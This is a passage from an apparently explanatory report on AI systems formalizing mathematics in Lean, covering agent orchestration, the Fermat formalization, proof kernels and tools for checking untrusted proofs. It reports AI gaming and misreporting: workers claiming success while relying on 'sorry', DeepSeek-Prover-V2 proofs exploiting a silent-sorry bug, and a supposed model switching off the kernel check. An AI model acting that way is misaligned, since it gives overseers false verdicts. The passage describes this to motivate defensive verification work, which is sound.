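- The *workers* are short-lived and get one bounded task each. A *prover* tries to prove a lemma, a *refuter* tries to show that a proposed statement is false or empty, and a *researcher* searches the project and Mathlib for results that already exist.

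The agent starts with the main theorem and works downwards. When a proof needs a missing ingredient, the agent leaves a hole, and Lean displays the exact statement that would fill it. That statement becomes a new lemma, with `sorry` standing in for its proof. For instance, the theorem that Hamilton's equation has a solution for a short time was reduced to four ingredients, including a solution to a modified equation that is easier to handle. Taking the lemma from the hole keeps agents from stating a stronger one than the proof needs, which would be harder to prove and may be false. An agent might otherwise ask for an estimate at every point when an average would do.

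If the main proof compiles at this stage, the lemmas together imply the theorem, but the lemmas themselves may still be false. The project is finished only when the main theorem no longer depends, directly or indirectly, on a `sorry`.

A worker's report is weak evidence by itself, because it would read the same whether or not the work was correct. A prover can report success when its proof still depends on a lemma containing `sorry`, or when it has proved a statement slightly different from the one the parent needs. A researcher can describe a Mathlib lemma correctly except for one hypothesis. So the orchestrator reads the edited source, inspects the exact statement as Lean elaborated it, compiles the file and lists the axioms the proof uses. It also reruns a refuter's counterexample, opens the lemma that a researcher claims to have found, and looks for changes outside the assigned task.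 Chow and colleagues call the three tiers "a division of context, not a hierarchy of trust", so the leader's report would not count for more than a worker's.

The rules changed during the project, and Chow and colleagues do not claim that every earlier run followed all of them. This doesn't affect the finished proof, which Lean checks the same way however it was produced. But nobody knows how much each rule contributed, because the rules changed and the project didn't compare its system with a simpler one.

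### Fermat's last theorem

Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so formalizing it would yield no new theorem, unlike the later work on the Riemann hypothesis. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard started a project to formalize the proof in Lean. According to Communications of the ACM, he estimated that the work would take about 100 person-years.

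Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude formalized the proof in 11 days in August 2026, producing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 30,300 theorems, about 29,500 of which the final proof uses. The run generated about six billion tokens (word fragments) of output. A companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, gives 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller supporting lemmas, and puts the code at 10.5 million lines without automatically generated boilerplate. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally set priorities, but they wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. The comparison with 100 person-years somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, because Buzzard's project follows a more modern route and aims at general results that other people can read and reuse.

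Claude's first attempts failed when the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues built around the separation of statements and proofs (*Prove2Me*, 2026). Nobody can alter a statement once it is posted. To prove it, an agent submits a Lean file containing a theorem named `solution` with exactly the same statement, no `sorry` and no new axioms. An agent can also disprove a statement by submitting a proof of its negation. A proof may rely on other posted statements that are still open, and those then become tasks for other agents.

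The platform compiles each proof separately and assumes the statements that the proof relies on. This saves a lot of computing, but a theorem that the platform marks as proved still needs an end-to-end check. If theorem A's proof used theorem B and B's proof used A, each file would compile, but neither theorem would be proved. The Anthropic team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and then built them as a single Lean project that fails if the final theorem depends on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. They also ran two outside checking tools, one of them an independently written kernel.

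The agents usually reviewed each other's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had reasoned about but not computed. Such mistakes waste time but don't make the theorem's proof invalid, because a false lemma has no valid proof.

Claude's proof is complete but awkward to use. In an assessment that Anthropic quotes, Claude says that a clean build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores, that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word copies of another, and that moving to a slightly newer version of Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files. The recipient therefore also needs to know which versions the proof was written for, and Prove2Me ties every statement to a specific version. The untidiness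 doesn't make the proof less valid. Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a public benchmark, likewise requires only that a solution is correct and passes the automatic tests, and does not try to measure readability.

### When the easiest proof is of the wrong statement

AlphaProof and the agents of 2026 get the same signal from the checker, which is that it has accepted a proof of the formal statement. If that statement is weaker than people intended, the checker accepts a trivial proof as readily as a deep one, and a search is likely to find the trivial one first. As with a faulty checker, training then reinforces the method that found the proof, such as looking for an extreme case where the hypotheses can't hold.

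Errors in formal statements, like those of a fallible grader, do the most damage where real successes are rare. DeepMind's system solved 9 of 353 Erdős statements. If it had also proved another nine that were trivial because of a slip like the arrow in the primes example, fewer than 3% of the formal statements would have been wrong, but half of the accepted proofs would have been worthless. Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts compare the formal statement with the original problem after each success. For the OEIS conjectures, which a language model had translated, the agent first had to prove that the formal definition gave the right opening terms of the sequence. This check catches a wrong definition but not a mistranslated conjecture about a correctly defined sequence, and the 44 successes include only those that also passed a manual review. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of other formalized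 statements that found only about 43% of the proved ones faithful to the original.

The Erdős run also turned up problems whose original wording was unclear. Two of them asked about the "density" of a set, meaning roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. As one counts further, that share may approach a limit, called the natural density, or keep fluctuating. The agent took "density" to mean natural density and found proofs for both problems. The team then changed the wording to "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other, which exist even if the share fluctuates, and the agent solved those versions too. In another case, the agent proved a result about real-valued functions, but Ben Green, who had posed the question, explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample for the complex case, and the agent proved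 that it was one.

In a large formalization, this danger lies mainly in the top-level statements. If an intermediate lemma is too weak, an agent can prove it easily, but the proof of the theorem that depends on it won't compile. Chen and colleagues rely on this when they ask people to audit only a project's main theorem, its definitions and a few milestone lemmas, and let agents add the rest freely. For Fermat's Last Theorem the audit is easy, because the statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers.

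Hamilton's theorem leaves more room for error because its statement depends on formal definitions of curvature and of three-dimensional spaces. An assumption may also implicitly contain the conclusion, which the kernel would not detect. Chow and colleagues searched the short-time existence theorem for such assumptions and found none, though they were reviewing their own work. Their refuter agents also try to refute statements, but Chow and colleagues do not count a failed attempt as evidence that a statement is true.

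Auditing the top-level statement also doesn't establish that the intermediate theorems state what their names suggest. The Fermat proof contains theorems named after Ribet, Mazur and Wiles, but Claude proved them only in the special cases the argument needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. Anyone who reuses one of them elsewhere has to audit its statement separately.

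## How a small kernel checks a proof

Lean's kernel contains no number theory, but it accepted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It could do so because proofs reach the kernel in a form where checking a step mostly means checking that a function receives an input of the right type.

### A proof is a program, a statement is its type

Programming languages sort data into *types*, such as whole numbers and text. A function that turns a whole number into text has the type `Number → Text`, and a compiler rejects a program that passes the function anything else. In Lean, a statement A is also a type, and anything of that type is a proof of A. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B, so Lean uses the same arrow for implications and functions.

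Suppose that A is true, that A implies B, and that B implies C. In Lean, the theorem that C is true and its proof take three lines:

```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop)
    (a : A) (f : A → B) (g : B → C) : C :=
  g (f a)
```

`Prop` is the type of all statements, so A, B and C can be any statements. The second line names the assumptions: `a` is a proof of A, and `f` and `g` are proofs of the two implications. It ends with C, the statement the theorem proves. The third line is the proof. Applying `f` to `a` gives a proof of B, and applying `g` to that gives a proof of C. The kernel would reject `g a`, because `g` takes a proof of B and `a` is a proof of A.

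A proof of a "for every" statement is also a function. For example, a proof that every number has some property takes a number and returns a proof that this number has it. The type of the output depends on the input, so logicians call a system like Lean's a *dependent type theory*.

Functions that run forever would let users prove false statements. A programmer could declare a function `loop` that returns a proof of 0 = 1 and define it as a call to itself. The types would match, although the function would never return anything. A proof assistant built this way therefore has to exclude such definitions, and Lean and Rocq do this in different places.

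### From source text to the kernel

The tactics in the earlier proof that a ≤ b and b ≤ c give a ≤ c + 1 built the term on the first line below. The second line shows the same term with the details the kernel needs:

```
short form:  Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans h₁ h₂)
full form:   @Nat.le_succ_of_le a c (@Nat.le_trans a b c h₁ h₂)
```

The lemma `Nat.le_trans` applies to any three natural numbers, and the short form omits the three being used. Lean's *elaborator* infers them from the types of `h₁` and `h₂`. It also replaces notation with definitions. The sign ≤ can mean different things for natural numbers, real numbers and sets, so the elaborator turns `a ≤ c` into `@LE.le ℕ instLENat a c`, which identifies the version for natural numbers.

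Filling in such details can require guesswork. In *The Lean Theorem Prover (system description)* (2015), de Moura, Kong and colleagues give the example of a user who has proofs of a = b and of a statement of the form R(f(a, a), a), and wants to replace a with b in the statement. The user may mean every occurrence or only some, so the elaborator has to use the context and try the possibilities until one fits. A single definition can produce thousands of constraints of this and other kinds, which the elaborator has to solve together.

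If a bug in the elaborator produces a wrong proof term, the kernel rejects it, just as it would if the bug were in the tactic `omega`. But the elaborator also translates the theorem's *statement*, and the kernel checks the proof against that translation. If the elaborator assigns a symbol an unexpected meaning, the kernel can correctly accept a proof of something the user didn't mean. *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces a list by Lean developer Mario Carneiro of what Lean users have to trust, which includes this translation.

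The kernel checks the full form from the inside out. With a, b and c filled in, `Nat.le_trans` is a function with two inputs. The first has to prove a ≤ b and the second b ≤ c, and the output then proves a ≤ c. `h₁` and `h₂` have the right types, so the inner part is a proof of a ≤ c. `Nat.le_succ_of_le` takes such a proof and returns a proof that a ≤ succ c, where succ c is the number after c.

The theorem, however, is about c + 1, not succ c. So the kernel expands the definition of addition, in which c + 1 is the successor of c + 0, and c + 0 is c. The two expressions are therefore the same, and the kernel accepts the theorem. It then adds the theorem to its *environment*, the collection of everything it has accepted so far, so that later proofs can use the theorem by name.

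Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by counting up successors would be impractical, so Lean's kernel has built-in arithmetic for natural numbers. This arithmetic is fast, but it adds code that could contain a mistake.

### De Bruijn's design: keep the whole proof

The idea of storing proofs as typed objects that a computer can check goes back to the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk, in *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, date his system Automath to 1967–68. Part of the inspiration was a very involved proof that he checked by hand on a large sheet of paper, drawing lines to show where each assumption applied. De Bruijn seems to have found the link between proofs and programs, which logicians call the Curry–Howard correspondence, mostly independently.

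Automath represented proofs slightly less directly than Lean does. Each formula b had a separate type, `TRUE(b)`, for its proofs. Modus ponens was a function called `modpon`, which took proofs of b and "b implies c" and returned a proof of c. To prove that p implies p, the user wrote a function that returns its input, then applied another rule to turn that function into a proof of the implication. In Lean, the function `fun h : p => h` is already the proof.

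In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) distinguishes the *proof document*, which the user writes, from the *proof object*, which contains the low-level steps. A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion*, a term he takes from Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, if a small independent program can check its proofs. The checker reads only the proof object. Someone who distrusts the proof assistant can write their own checker, and then has to trust only that checker and the logic.

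The biggest Automath project, L. S. van Benthem Jutting's translation of Edmund Landau's textbook on the number systems, shows what storing everything makes possible. In 2002, long after de Bruijn's project had ended, Wiedijk wrote a new implementation of the Automath dialect that the translation uses.

The drawback is that exported proofs can be large. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda*, a page from a public test site for Lean checkers, lists an export of proofs about Cedar, a language for writing access rules. The file is 728.6 megabytes and has 13.4 million lines.

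### Milner's design: keep only the theorem

In 1972, Robin Milner was working on a proof assistant called Stanford LCF. Paulson recalls that the laboratory's computer could address little more than one megabyte of memory, which dozens of researchers shared, and proof objects filled it easily. For the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. Mike Gordon, whom Paulson quotes, compared this to a lecturer wiping the early parts of a proof off a small blackboard to make room for later ones.

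Discarding a proof is safe only if nobody can pass off an unproved statement as a theorem. Milner made theorems a *protected data type*, which other code can use but whose values only the kernel can create. Here is a simplified kernel of this kind, as the rest of the system sees it:

```
type thm
val assume       : formula -> thm       (* A follows from A *)
val modus_ponens : thm -> thm -> thm    (* from A → B and A, get B *)
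```

Suppose `ab`, `bc` and `a` are theorems stating that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A holds. The command `modus_ponens bc (modus_ponens ab a)` then produces the theorem C. At each step, the function checks that its first input is an implication and its second is the left-hand side of that implication, and returns an error otherwise. A tactic can run thousands of such commands and contain many mistakes, but the worst outcome is that it produces no theorem, because the programming language's type checker rejects any code that tries to create a `thm` in another way.

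The command resembles Lean's `g (f a)`, but Lean stores that expression for another program to examine later, whereas LCF runs the command and keeps only the theorem C. LCF's types separate theorems from other data, and a theorem that 2 + 2 = 4 has the same type as a theorem about prime numbers. Paulson stresses that the LCF design has nothing to do with treating statements as types.

Rocq and Lean follow de Bruijn's design, while HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle follow Milner's LCF design. LCF systems use less memory, but Paulson notes that they don't give a sceptic a certificate to check independently. The sceptic has to trust the kernel and the programming language that protects it. In principle, a developer can make such a kernel log every inference, but the log then takes up a lot of storage.

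Some proof assistants use neither design. Mizar, PVS and ACL2 have no small kernel, as Wiedijk (2014) points out in *response to Lasse Rempe-Gillen*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. People have used these systems for serious work, but their users have to trust more code.

Paulson thinks both designs wrongly ignore the proof that people write. A sceptical mathematician may not care about protected data types or a second checker, since both are still computer code. Paulson wants proof documents to be readable, with the intermediate statements written out. Readable proofs can also reveal a wrong definition, because the steps then don't follow the expected argument. This approach is much harder to apply to AI-written proofs with millions of lines.

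### What the verdict depends on

Even when the kernel has accepted a proof, the result depends on the axioms, the kernel's code, the compiler and the hardware. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. Most of mathematics in Lean needs at most three:

- `propext` states that two statements are equal if each implies the other. A proof can then replace one with the other anywhere.
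- `Quot.sound` is for types that treat different items as the same, such as fractions, where 1/2 and 2/4 are one number. It makes such items equal in the new type. Lean also uses it to prove that two functions are equal if they always give the same output.
- `Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one member and returns a member, without specifying which. Together with the other two axioms, it implies that every statement is either true or false.

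Ordinary mathematics relies on all three principles, usually without comment. Lean's logic together with these axioms must still be consistent, and Carneiro proved in 2019 that it is, provided that ordinary set theory remains consistent when one adds axioms stating that certain very large sets exist. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system this strong can't prove its own consistency.

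The kernel's code also has to implement the logic correctly. *Type Checking in Lean 4* extends Carneiro's list with the kernel's special treatment of numbers and text. If the built-in arithmetic gave a wrong product, for example, the kernel could accept a false equation.

The kernel is itself a compiled program, so a compiler error could change how it behaves. Users can also rely on the compiler more directly by using the tactic `native_decide`. Suppose a proof needs the fact that a long calculation returns `true`. The kernel could do the calculation itself, but slowly. `native_decide` compiles the calculation, runs it at full speed, and adds an axiom stating that the result is `true`, so the kernel doesn't repeat the calculation.

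*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates the risk with a very short bogus proof. The `#print axioms` output for the proof lists the three standard axioms and a fourth that `native_decide` added, so anyone who read the list would know that the proof also depended on the compiler.

Faults can also lie in the hardware or compiler that a proof checker depends on. In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) mention the 1994 Pentium processor, which got some divisions wrong, and a lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a tampered compiler can corrupt a program whose source code is clean. They conclude that confidence in machine proofs rests on systems nobody can examine completely. That is true, although rechecking a proof on different machines, which Pollack discusses, would catch most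 random hardware errors.

### Certificates from SAT solvers

A *SAT solver* looks for true and false values that satisfy a list of constraints. It can work as a certifying algorithm of the kind McConnell and colleagues describe. If it finds such values, anyone can check them by substituting them into the constraints. If it reports that none exist, it needs to supply a certificate.

Take these four constraints on x and y:

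```
x or y
x or not y
not x or y
not x or not y
```

The certificate could start with the line "x", the claim that x must be true. To test this, the checker sets x to false. The first constraint then requires y to be true and the second requires it to be false, so x can't be false. The checker adds "x" to the list of constraints. But if x is true, the third constraint requires y to be true and the fourth requires it to be false, so no values satisfy all four constraints.

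Certificates can be enormous. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can colour the positive whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825. A suitable colouring proves the first part. The second needed a certificate of about 200 terabytes, which Yu and Jia say takes about two days to recheck on a modern computing cluster. They also mention a later result on a different colouring problem, with a certificate of two petabytes. Checking random parts wouldn't help much, because a single wrong step could invalidate the proof.

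A certificate like this shows only that no values satisfy the constraints. Someone first has to translate the mathematical problem into constraints, and a mistake there can make a problem with solutions look impossible. *PBLEAN* (Szeider, 2026) addresses this with a tool that turns solver certificates into Lean theorems about the original problem. The user proves in Lean that if the constraints have no solution, the original problem has none either, and Lean then combines this proof with the certificate.

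PBLean works with constraints such as 3x₁ + 5x₂ ≥ 4, where each variable is 0 or 1. Such constraints can make certificates much shorter. Suppose n + 1 pigeons have to go into n holes, with at most one pigeon in each hole. Each pigeon needs a hole, so adding the constraints for the pigeons gives at least n + 1 placements, while adding the constraints for the holes gives at most n. Deriving this contradiction takes only a few additions, but a certificate in the simpler system that many SAT solvers use has to grow exponentially with the number of pigeons.

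Szeider tried two ways of checking certificates in Lean. One turns every step into part of a proof term, which the kernel checks in full. The other, called *reflection*, uses a checking program written in Lean. Szeider proved once that this program returns `true` only if the constraints have no solution, and `native_decide` runs a compiled version of it on each certificate.

The main test used Paley graphs, which have a prime number p of points, numbered from 0 to p − 1. A line joins two points if their difference leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by p. The task was to find the largest set of points with no lines between them. The table shows how long Lean took to check that no larger set exists:

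| Points in the graph | Lines in the certificate | Full proof term | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 35 | 1.2 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 29 | 233 | 19.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 37 | 554 | over 60 seconds (stopped) | 1.3 seconds |
| 101 | 62,924 | not finished within 60 seconds | 200 seconds |

Reflection is much faster because the kernel does not check each step. However, the theorem then also depends on Lean's compiler, and `Lean.trustCompiler` is listed among the theorem's axioms. Full proof terms avoid this dependence, but for certificates with thousands of steps they use up the computer's memory.

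CakePB, an existing tool, is a separate checker with a formal proof that both the program and its compilation are correct, so users have to trust very little code. But it outputs only a verdict, while PBLean produces a theorem that later Lean proofs can use. One such proof shows that the largest set of this kind can be smaller in a larger Paley graph, since it has 6 points in the graph with 97 points but only 5 in the graph with 101.

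### How much should a kernel do?

Kernels described as small vary widely in size. HOL Light's has fewer than 500 lines. According to de Moura and colleagues, Lean's had about 6,000 lines of C++ in 2015 for checking types and handling terms, and another 700 for data types such as lists and trees. That count is for an early version of Lean and may be well off for the present one. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"* gives a more recent indication. It describes a version of Lean's kernel rewritten in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, which takes up 61.6 kilobytes when compiled. Wiedijk considers only the kernels of HOL-based systems truly small, and describes Rocq's as interesting but large.

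The main reason for the difference is where each system handles data types and recursive functions:

| | HOL Light | Lean | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored after a check | The theorem | The theorem and its proof term | The theorem and its proof term |
| New data types | Constructed and proved correct outside the kernel | Checked by the kernel | Checked by the kernel |
| Recursive functions | Constructed and proved correct outside the kernel | Translated outside the kernel into a basic form of recursion, which the kernel checks | Checked by the kernel, including a test that they terminate |
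| Kernel size | Under 500 lines | About 6,700 lines in 2015 | Large, according to Wiedijk |

To add lists to HOL Light, for example, a program outside the kernel constructs them from existing types and then proves that they behave like lists. The kernel handles only ordinary definitions and proofs. If the construction is wrong, the proofs fail. In Lean, the user declares that a list is either empty or an item followed by another list, and the kernel itself checks whether this declaration is acceptable. A bug in that check may let in a contradiction.

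Carneiro, in a paper on a Lean checker written in Lean, explains that Lean's designers wanted a smaller kernel than Rocq's, partly because of regular reports of faults caused by interactions between features of Rocq's kernel. This is one reason Lean's kernel has no termination test. But Lean 4's kernel does more than Lean 3's. Lean 3 translated *nested* data types, such as a tree whose branches are stored in a list, into simpler ones before they reached the kernel, whereas Lean 4's kernel handles them directly.

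In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. Lean accepted it because of a fault in the code for nested data types. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, Isabelle's creator Paulson used the case to ask why kernels such as Lean's and Rocq's do so much. He argues that HOL Light and similar systems can construct data types and recursive functions from much simpler rules. He also acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, so a simpler design doesn't guarantee a correct one.

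The best argument for a richer kernel is that it makes calculations easier to handle. HOL Light's kernel does almost no calculation, so each step has to go through a basic rule. This takes time, but the steps don't fill up memory because the system discards them. If Lean recorded every step of every calculation in its proof terms, the terms could become too large to use, as Szeider's tests show on a small scale. Letting the kernel calculate keeps them short. Many Rocq and Lean users also want their definitions to work as programs, and it is convenient if the kernel can run them.

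Another argument is that a very small kernel makes more work for everyone who builds on it. In *Foundational, Compositional (Co)datatypes for Higher-Order Logic*, Traytel, Popescu and Blanchette describe the older constructions of data types in HOL systems as inefficient and inflexible. These constructions also couldn't produce types with infinitely deep structures. They designed a better method, which needed new mathematics to do something that Lean and Rocq users get from a kernel rule, but didn't require anyone to trust additional code.

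The claim that small kernels are too slow for large proofs is less certain. *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, an early comparison of the LCF approach with reflection, argues that critics of LCF had not shown it to be too slow, and that reflection had not yet proved its practical value. HOL Light has since checked a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. Yu and Jia put that proof at hundreds of millions of basic steps. Szeider's results show that reflection can also be very useful, at least when a system would otherwise have to store every step.

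A small kernel is also easier to prove correct. *HOL with Definitions*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, gives a machine-checked proof that HOL Light's logic is sound and that a version of its kernel written in the programming language CakeML follows that logic. Kumar later co-authored Candle, a verified proof checker. His company now uses it, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, so he had a commercial interest in drawing attention to Lean's fault, but that doesn't affect whether the fault was real.

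Paulson's case is strongest for features such as nested data types, which other code can translate into simpler ones. If that code is moved out of the kernel, a mistake in it would usually cause a proof to fail instead of making a false theorem acceptable, although the code itself would be no more reliable. The case is weaker for calculation, because a system that keeps its proofs would have to store many more steps.

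## From a submitted file to a verdict

A generator usually hands over a file of Lean source text, not a finished proof term. Lean then *compiles* the file, which means that it runs each command in order and passes the resulting terms to the kernel. A file that compiles without errors may still fail to prove anything, as these lines show:

```
theorem gap : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry        -- compiles, with a warning

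axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem borrowed : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut   -- compiles without a warning

def named : Prop := 2 + 2 = 5              -- compiles, but proves nothing
```

The theorem `gap` has a `sorry` where its proof should be, and `borrowed` follows from an axiom that the file adds. The last line only gives a false statement a name. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who claim to have a Lean proof, warns that users sometimes confuse naming a statement with proving it.

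The guide mentions other problems. Lean lets users redefine the natural numbers or the plus sign, so a theorem that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem can be about something else. If the main proof is in a file that the rest of the project never imports, the project can compile without Lean reading the proof. Compiling can also be dangerous because tactics are programs. A file may contain new tactics that can change other files on the computer when they run, including files that someone will use to check the proof.

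### Honest and malicious submissions

How much checking a file needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls a submission *honest* if it is meant to be a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes or buggy tactics. A *malicious* submission contains code written to mislead the user, exploit a bug or compromise the system. The manual counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious.

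A case from April 2025 supports this strictness, even though an AI model doesn't have to intend any deception. The AI company DeepSeek had published proofs by its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and a reader, Wang Jingting, noticed that some of them were not proofs. Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat site, includes an account of the case. In an old version of Lean, a tactic could fail to find a proof and then close the goal with `sorry` without showing a warning. The model's proofs exploited this bug. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow describes an AI model that isn't malicious but is good at finding subtle bugs as a kind of adversary distinct from both a hostile state and a person who won't admit a mistake.

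### Checks for an honest attempt

When the kernel has accepted a theorem, two blue ticks appear beside it in the editor. According to the manual, these are enough for everyday work. They rule out an unfinished proof, a `sorry` in the theorem itself, and a tactic that built a wrong term, but not a `sorry` in an earlier result that the proof depends on. For example, a theorem proved using `gap`, which contains a `sorry`, would still get its ticks.

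The command `#print axioms` solves this problem because it follows every dependency. It lists `sorryAx` for `gap` and `shortcut` for `borrowed`. For `named` it reports no axioms, which looks like a perfect result although there is no proof. The user still has to check that the name belongs to a theorem and read what the theorem states.

A submission can also interfere with the listing, since the command runs in the same Lean session as the submission's own code. In September 2023, Jannis Limperg showed that a false statement could be proved without `#print axioms` flagging the proof. This probably prompted the development of `lean4checker`, which reads the `.olean` files where Lean stores a compiled project and sends their contents through the kernel again without rerunning the tactics. It catches theorems that code added to Lean's records without a kernel check, as well as bugs in how Lean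 keeps those records.

The manual recommends running `lean4checker` routinely, partly to deter simple attacks. `lean4checker` does little against a determined attacker, because the submission's code has already run by the time it starts, and it doesn't validate the format of the files it reads. In a February 2026 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), James E Hanson considers it useful only against basic tampering.

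### SafeVerify: comparing the proof with a target

`lean4checker` can't check whether a submission proves the intended theorem. SafeVerify, by the developer GasStationManager, compares the compiled submission with a compiled target file that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. According to SafeVerify's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the submission must contain a theorem with the same name and statement, leave the target's completed definitions unchanged, and use only the three standard axioms. SafeVerify also replays both files through the kernel, but not the libraries they import. A person then has to read only the target.

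SafeVerify starts from compiled files, so it offers no protection while the submission compiles. An earlier version of its page on Reservoir advised users to compile in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. A January 2026 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive mentions newly discovered tricks that work against SafeVerify but not against a newer tool, comparator.

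### Comparator, step by step

The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, originally built comparator for the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of competitions for AI systems. Henrik Böving, who developed comparator, explains its design in Rute's *FRO's new verifier* (2025). The user trusts the file that states the theorem and assumes that the submission may be "arbitrarily evil".

Suppose an organiser offers a prize for a proof that for every number n there is a prime at least as large as n. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the check then works like this:

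1. The organiser writes a *challenge file* with the theorem and a `sorry`, and lists the permitted axioms. The person who submits a proof no longer controls the question. This works only if the organiser hasn't already compiled the submission on the same machine, because its code could have altered the challenge file.
2. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox that lets it write to little besides the project's build folder. Any hostile code can run, but it can't change the challenge or comparator itself unless it escapes from the sandbox.
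3. A separate program, also in a sandbox, converts the compiled result into plain data. Lean normally loads compiled files straight into memory and follows the memory addresses in them, so a specially made file could take over the program that reads it. Here an attacker would gain control only of the converter, which can do nothing but send data to comparator.
4. Outside the sandbox, comparator matches the proved statement against the challenge, along with every definition the statement depends on. This stops a submission that has redefined "prime" or the sign ≥. The match has to be exact, so comparator rejects a proof that there is always a prime *greater* than n until the submitter adds the short step to the required version.
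5. Comparator looks for axioms that are not on the organiser's list. It finds any hidden `sorry` at this point.
6. The kernel checks the exported proofs, including those from Mathlib. Code that planted an unchecked theorem in Lean's records gains nothing, because the kernel now has to accept that theorem too.

In October 2025, Böving reported that checking one proof of an Erdős problem took 20 seconds on a single processor core. The part of comparator that compares statements, checks axioms and calls the kernel had only 176 lines of code.

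The organiser still relies on the sandbox, the operating system, Lean's logic and the kernel. The sandboxing software has had a known hole, and the command that Reservoir gives for running comparator includes an extra restriction to guard against it. Comparator can't correct an error in the kernel, and the release notes for *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* list kernel bugs that affected comparator's users unless they also ran an independent checker.

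The challenge file also has to state the right theorem. Rute wanted a tool that would automatically extract a challenge file from a large AI-generated project. Böving called this an easy trap, since the statement would come from the same untrusted source as the proof. Rute replied that many proofs never had a challenge file. He suggested that someone could restate the theorem independently and use the existing proof to prove the new statement. The second step should fail if the original statement is weaker than the new one.

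### Problems that ask for an answer

Some problems don't give a complete statement to prove, because the solver must find an answer as well as prove that it is right. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) estimate in *PutnamBench*, a benchmark based on the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, that about 60% of Putnam problems are of this kind. A challenge file can leave the answer open as a definition for the solver to fill in.

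If the challenge is to find a number greater than 37, a solver can answer 38 and prove that 37 < 38. But suppose the challenge is to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the solver must prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to the answer given. The intended answers are "true" and "false", but a solver can give the Riemann hypothesis itself as the answer, and the proof is then trivial because every statement is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so Reservoir tells users to have another verifier, possibly a person, look at every answer of this kind.

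### Leaderboards and training

The Lean formalization leaderboard counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the solution. Reservoir's *Lean Eval* describes the set-up as of November 2026. Solvers write in their own submission files, and a fixed file that they are not supposed to edit connects their proof to the challenge. By then, Lean included comparator, and the leaderboard required both Lean's kernel and an independently written one to accept each proof. Lean FRO listed Axiom Math's Axiom Prover in first place on 2 September 2026, with 264 problems solved.

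PutnamBench has 672 problems in Lean, and its maintainers have used SafeVerify on some of the submitted solutions. In the benchmark's original tests in 2024, fewer than 1% of the problems were solved. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's system solved all 672, and that the company sent the results to the maintainers for verification in August 2026. The system also changed 28 formal statements that did not match the original English problems. The company reviewed these corrections by hand, but the solver had still helped write the statements it went on to prove. Neither SafeVerify nor comparator can check whether such a change is correct, so the maintainers would have to approve the new statements before using them as targets.

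Developers can also publish a way to check their proofs along with the proofs themselves. Reservoir's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* gives a single command that compiles Axiom's solutions and runs SafeVerify on them. Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* describes a grading program for university courses that uses comparator to recheck its verdicts on students' homework proofs.

Such careful checks are harder to use when training an AI model. Limperg points out that expensive processors sit idle while a checker examines each batch of proofs, and Böving guesses that training would need a verdict within about a second. But a model trained with a fast, weak check may learn to exploit the weakness. Rute gives the example of a model that detects that the kernel is rejecting its proofs and switches off the kernel check. Niels Voss therefore asked that any faster version of comparator have a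 different name, so that nobody could confuse the two verdicts. Axiom Math's *comparator* describes one such arrangement, in which users choose between a quick check called `verify_proof` and the slower comparator.

### OpenAI's ten results

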